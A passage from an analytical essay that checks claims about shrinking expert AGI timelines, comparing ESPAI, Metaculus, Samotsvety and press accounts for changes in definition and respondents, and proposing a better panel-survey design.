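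To check whether the gap is stable, organizers can keep giving the old version to a random tenth or fifth of respondents in later rounds. If the gap changes by more than sampling error can explain, they need a new adjustment. They should also compare the gap across groups of respondents. If newcomers to AI react more strongly to the new wording than older researchers do, the overall gap will change with the share of newcomers.

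### The 80,000 Hours review

The review by 80,000 Hours first appeared in March 2025 as *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025). Todd covered five groups and wrote that "every group shortened their estimates in recent years".

| Group | Older forecast | Newer forecast | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | None given | AGI in 2–5 years (January 2025) | Not comparable |
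| Published AI researchers | 50% by 2060 (2022) | 50% by 2047 (2023) | Supported |
| Metaculus forecasters | 50 years away (2020) | 50% by 2031 (December 2024) | Weakly supported |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | None given | 25% by 2047 or 2048 (2022) | Not comparable |
| Samotsvety | 32% within 20 years (2022) | About 28% by 2030 (2023) | Weakly supported |

Todd wrote only that company leaders "appear to have recently shortened their estimates", and he marked their definition of AGI as unclear. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected that technology executives keep moving their predictions so that a breakthrough stays the same distance away, citing Elon Musk, who has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. An executive who says "three years" every year is moving the predicted date later. Testing the claim about AI company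 leaders would require dated forecasts from each of them for the same milestone.

The claim that published researchers' timelines have shortened passes nearly every check, since ESPAI kept its question and method and the drop was too large to be sampling error. The main doubt is whether people who expected HLMI soon had become more willing to respond. But Todd overstated the results for narrower milestones when he wrote that most of the researchers' other estimates "declined significantly". Estimates for the tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and about a third of them moved later.

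The Metaculus date moved earlier, but we don't know how much of the change came from newcomers. The timing is also puzzling. A commenter on Leong's post noticed that the forecast drifted later throughout 2021, then reversed around December, and couldn't think of an event that would explain the reversal. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median in January 2022 as 2055. By October 31, 2022, it was 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The median had therefore dropped by about 15 years before ChatGPT came out. Forecasters may have been reacting to other AI systems released that year, or new forecasters with shorter timelines may have joined.

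The tournament's superforecasters gave only one set of final forecasts, so there is no change to measure. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gave these forecasts little weight, partly because they came before "the dramatic shortening in timelines due to chatGPT". That may be a sensible reason to look for newer forecasts, but it assumes that superforecasters shortened their timelines too. LEAP's later results suggest they did, though LEAP asked a different question of a partly different group.

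Samotsvety (2022) combined forecasts from 11 members in September and gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years. Four months later, eight members gave average probabilities of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A straight line between those two figures gives about 50% by 2042, 18 points higher than the September forecast. The group says that nearly the same people took part both times, which makes this better evidence than it first appears.

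The method of combining answers also changed, but this explains almost none of the rise. In 2022 the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds. Applying the same method to the 2023 answers gives 30% by 2030 and 82% by 2100, both within one percentage point of the published averages. Todd's figure of 28% by 2030 probably comes from Atkinson, who fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves.

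The change of definition is a bigger problem. In 2022 AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. In 2023 it meant AI that can pass as human when judges compare it with a knowledgeable person who has access to experts. Neither milestone implies the other. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become extremely valuable, while a machine could pass the test but be unable to do physical work.

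The survey after the 2022 tournament used almost the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety did that year, and superforecasters considered AGI by that definition much less likely than AGI by the tournament's own definition. A change of definition could therefore account for much of Samotsvety's 18-point rise. But Samotsvety's members also gave reasons for changing their minds, including more time to think and experience with new AI systems, so some of the rise is probably genuine.

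Todd's review therefore supports the claim that published researchers shortened their estimates. Its evidence for two other groups is weaker, so it doesn't show that every group did. His conclusion that AGI before 2030 is "within the range of expert opinion" doesn't depend on the trend, because the forecasts he collected cover those years.

Sarma and colleagues also cite the 13-year drop in ESPAI's estimates and the fall in Metaculus's forecast from 50 years to five. Todd's review and the RAND report mostly draw on these same two series, so finding the trend in both adds little evidence that timelines have shortened.

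### From 2060 to "between 2030 and 2035"

TechBullion's *Where Are We on the AGI Timeline?* gives a typical press account of shrinking timelines. It reports that the median expert prediction was 2060 six years ago, 2059 in a 2022 AI Impacts survey and about 2047 by late 2023, and that "the most recent surveys from 2025" cluster between 2030 and 2035.

| Step | Probable sources | What changed | Result of the checks |
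|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 to 2059 | Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and the 2022 ESPAI | Definition and respondents | No measurable change |
| 2059 to 2047 | The 2022 and 2023 ESPAI | Minor data processing and more publication venues | Supported, as a move from 2060 to 2047 |
| 2047 to 2030–2035 | The 2023 ESPAI and an unnamed source | Unknown | Not comparable |

TechBullion doesn't name the source of its 2060 figure. The best match is Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which asked about an easier milestone than HLMI. A 2022 forecast of 2059 for HLMI would therefore imply that timelines shortened by at least one year. But ESPAI's organizers later recalculated 2059 as 2060, so the comparison no longer implies any shortening. If TechBullion's figure was instead rounded from the 2016 ESPAI's 2061, the two surveys used the same definition, and the forecast moved from 2061 to the recalculated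 2060 over six years.

The apparent trend also depends on the starting point. A comparison that began with the 2040 median in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* would show timelines lengthening by two decades, to 2061 in the 2016 ESPAI, before they shortened. That comparison would be no better, because the definition and the respondents both changed between the two surveys.

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is real, but TechBullion understates it by one year because it uses the unrevised figure of 2059.

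The last step has no identifiable source. AI Impacts lists no ESPAI round in 2025. One possible source is the AI Digest survey, which ran until early 2025 and had a median of 2030 among self-selected respondents. Another is a Longterm Wiki table that gives expert medians for HLMI of "≈2040" for 2024 and "≈2035" for 2025 without naming a survey. Recent surveys don't all cluster in the early 2030s, since LEAP's conditional median is 2050.

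The account as a whole claims a drop of 25 to 30 years, and 12 to 17 of those come from the last step. Published AI researchers may well have shortened their timelines again after 2023. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents results from the 2024 ESPAI, ends with "sooner than we thought". But extending the series requires the 50% year for HLMI, calculated in the same way as before.

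Similar mistakes occur in academic work. *Futures with Digital Minds* gives ESPAI's HLMI dates as 2061, 2050 and 2047, and describes the last change as "a 13-year shift in just two years". But 2050 and 2047 are only three years apart. The 2022 date was 2060, which does make the shift 13 years, but the two surveys were about 14 months apart, not two years.

### The best design for a future series

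A survey that measured the trend well would use the same wording in every round and ask about the same calendar years, such as 2035, 2045 and 2060. ESPAI instead asks about 10, 20 and 40 years from the survey date, so its analysts have to fit curves to compare rounds. A good survey would also keep small flaws in its wording. ESPAI's 40-year question was originally a mistake, since its other questions use 50 years, but the organizers have kept it so that the rounds remain comparable.

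The survey would follow a panel and add new members every year. Suppose 800 returning panelists raise their average probability of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 43%, while 400 new members average 52%. The overall average is then (800 × 43 + 400 × 52) / 1,200 = 46%. An ordinary survey would show only the six-point rise, but this one would also show that three points came from panelists who changed their minds and three from the new members.

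Some of the new recruits should be experienced researchers who could have joined the panel earlier. If their forecasts are similar to those of the returning panelists, the higher forecasts among new recruits probably reflect a new generation in the field. If the experienced recruits also give higher forecasts than the returning panelists, repeated surveys may have changed how the panelists answer, or the kind of people who agree to join may have changed.

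Organizers would publish every answer with an ID in place of the person's name, so that others could link each person's answers across years. They would also remove details that might identify well-known experts. Open data have already proved useful for ESPAI. Adamczewski found that the earlier analysis required running files by hand in an undocumented order. He rewrote the code and published it with the data, so anyone can now test how the choice of method affects the result.

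Finally, each round would include questions that resolve within a year or two. Samotsvety's track record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolved within 12 months, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on AGI. Short-term questions about AI would at least show who had underestimated or overestimated recent progress. Organizers could also ask panelists in advance how a particular result would change their probability of AGI by 2040. If a panelist says the result would add ten percentage points, but their forecast doesn't change after it occurs, either other news offset it or the panelist isn't updating.

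ESPAI has stable wording and published answers, and LEAP has a panel and short-term questions. Asking one random half of a sample ESPAI's HLMI question and the other half LEAP's AGI question would show how much the difference in definitions affects forecasts. Researchers would still need to adjust for differences between the two surveys' respondents before combining the results into one series.
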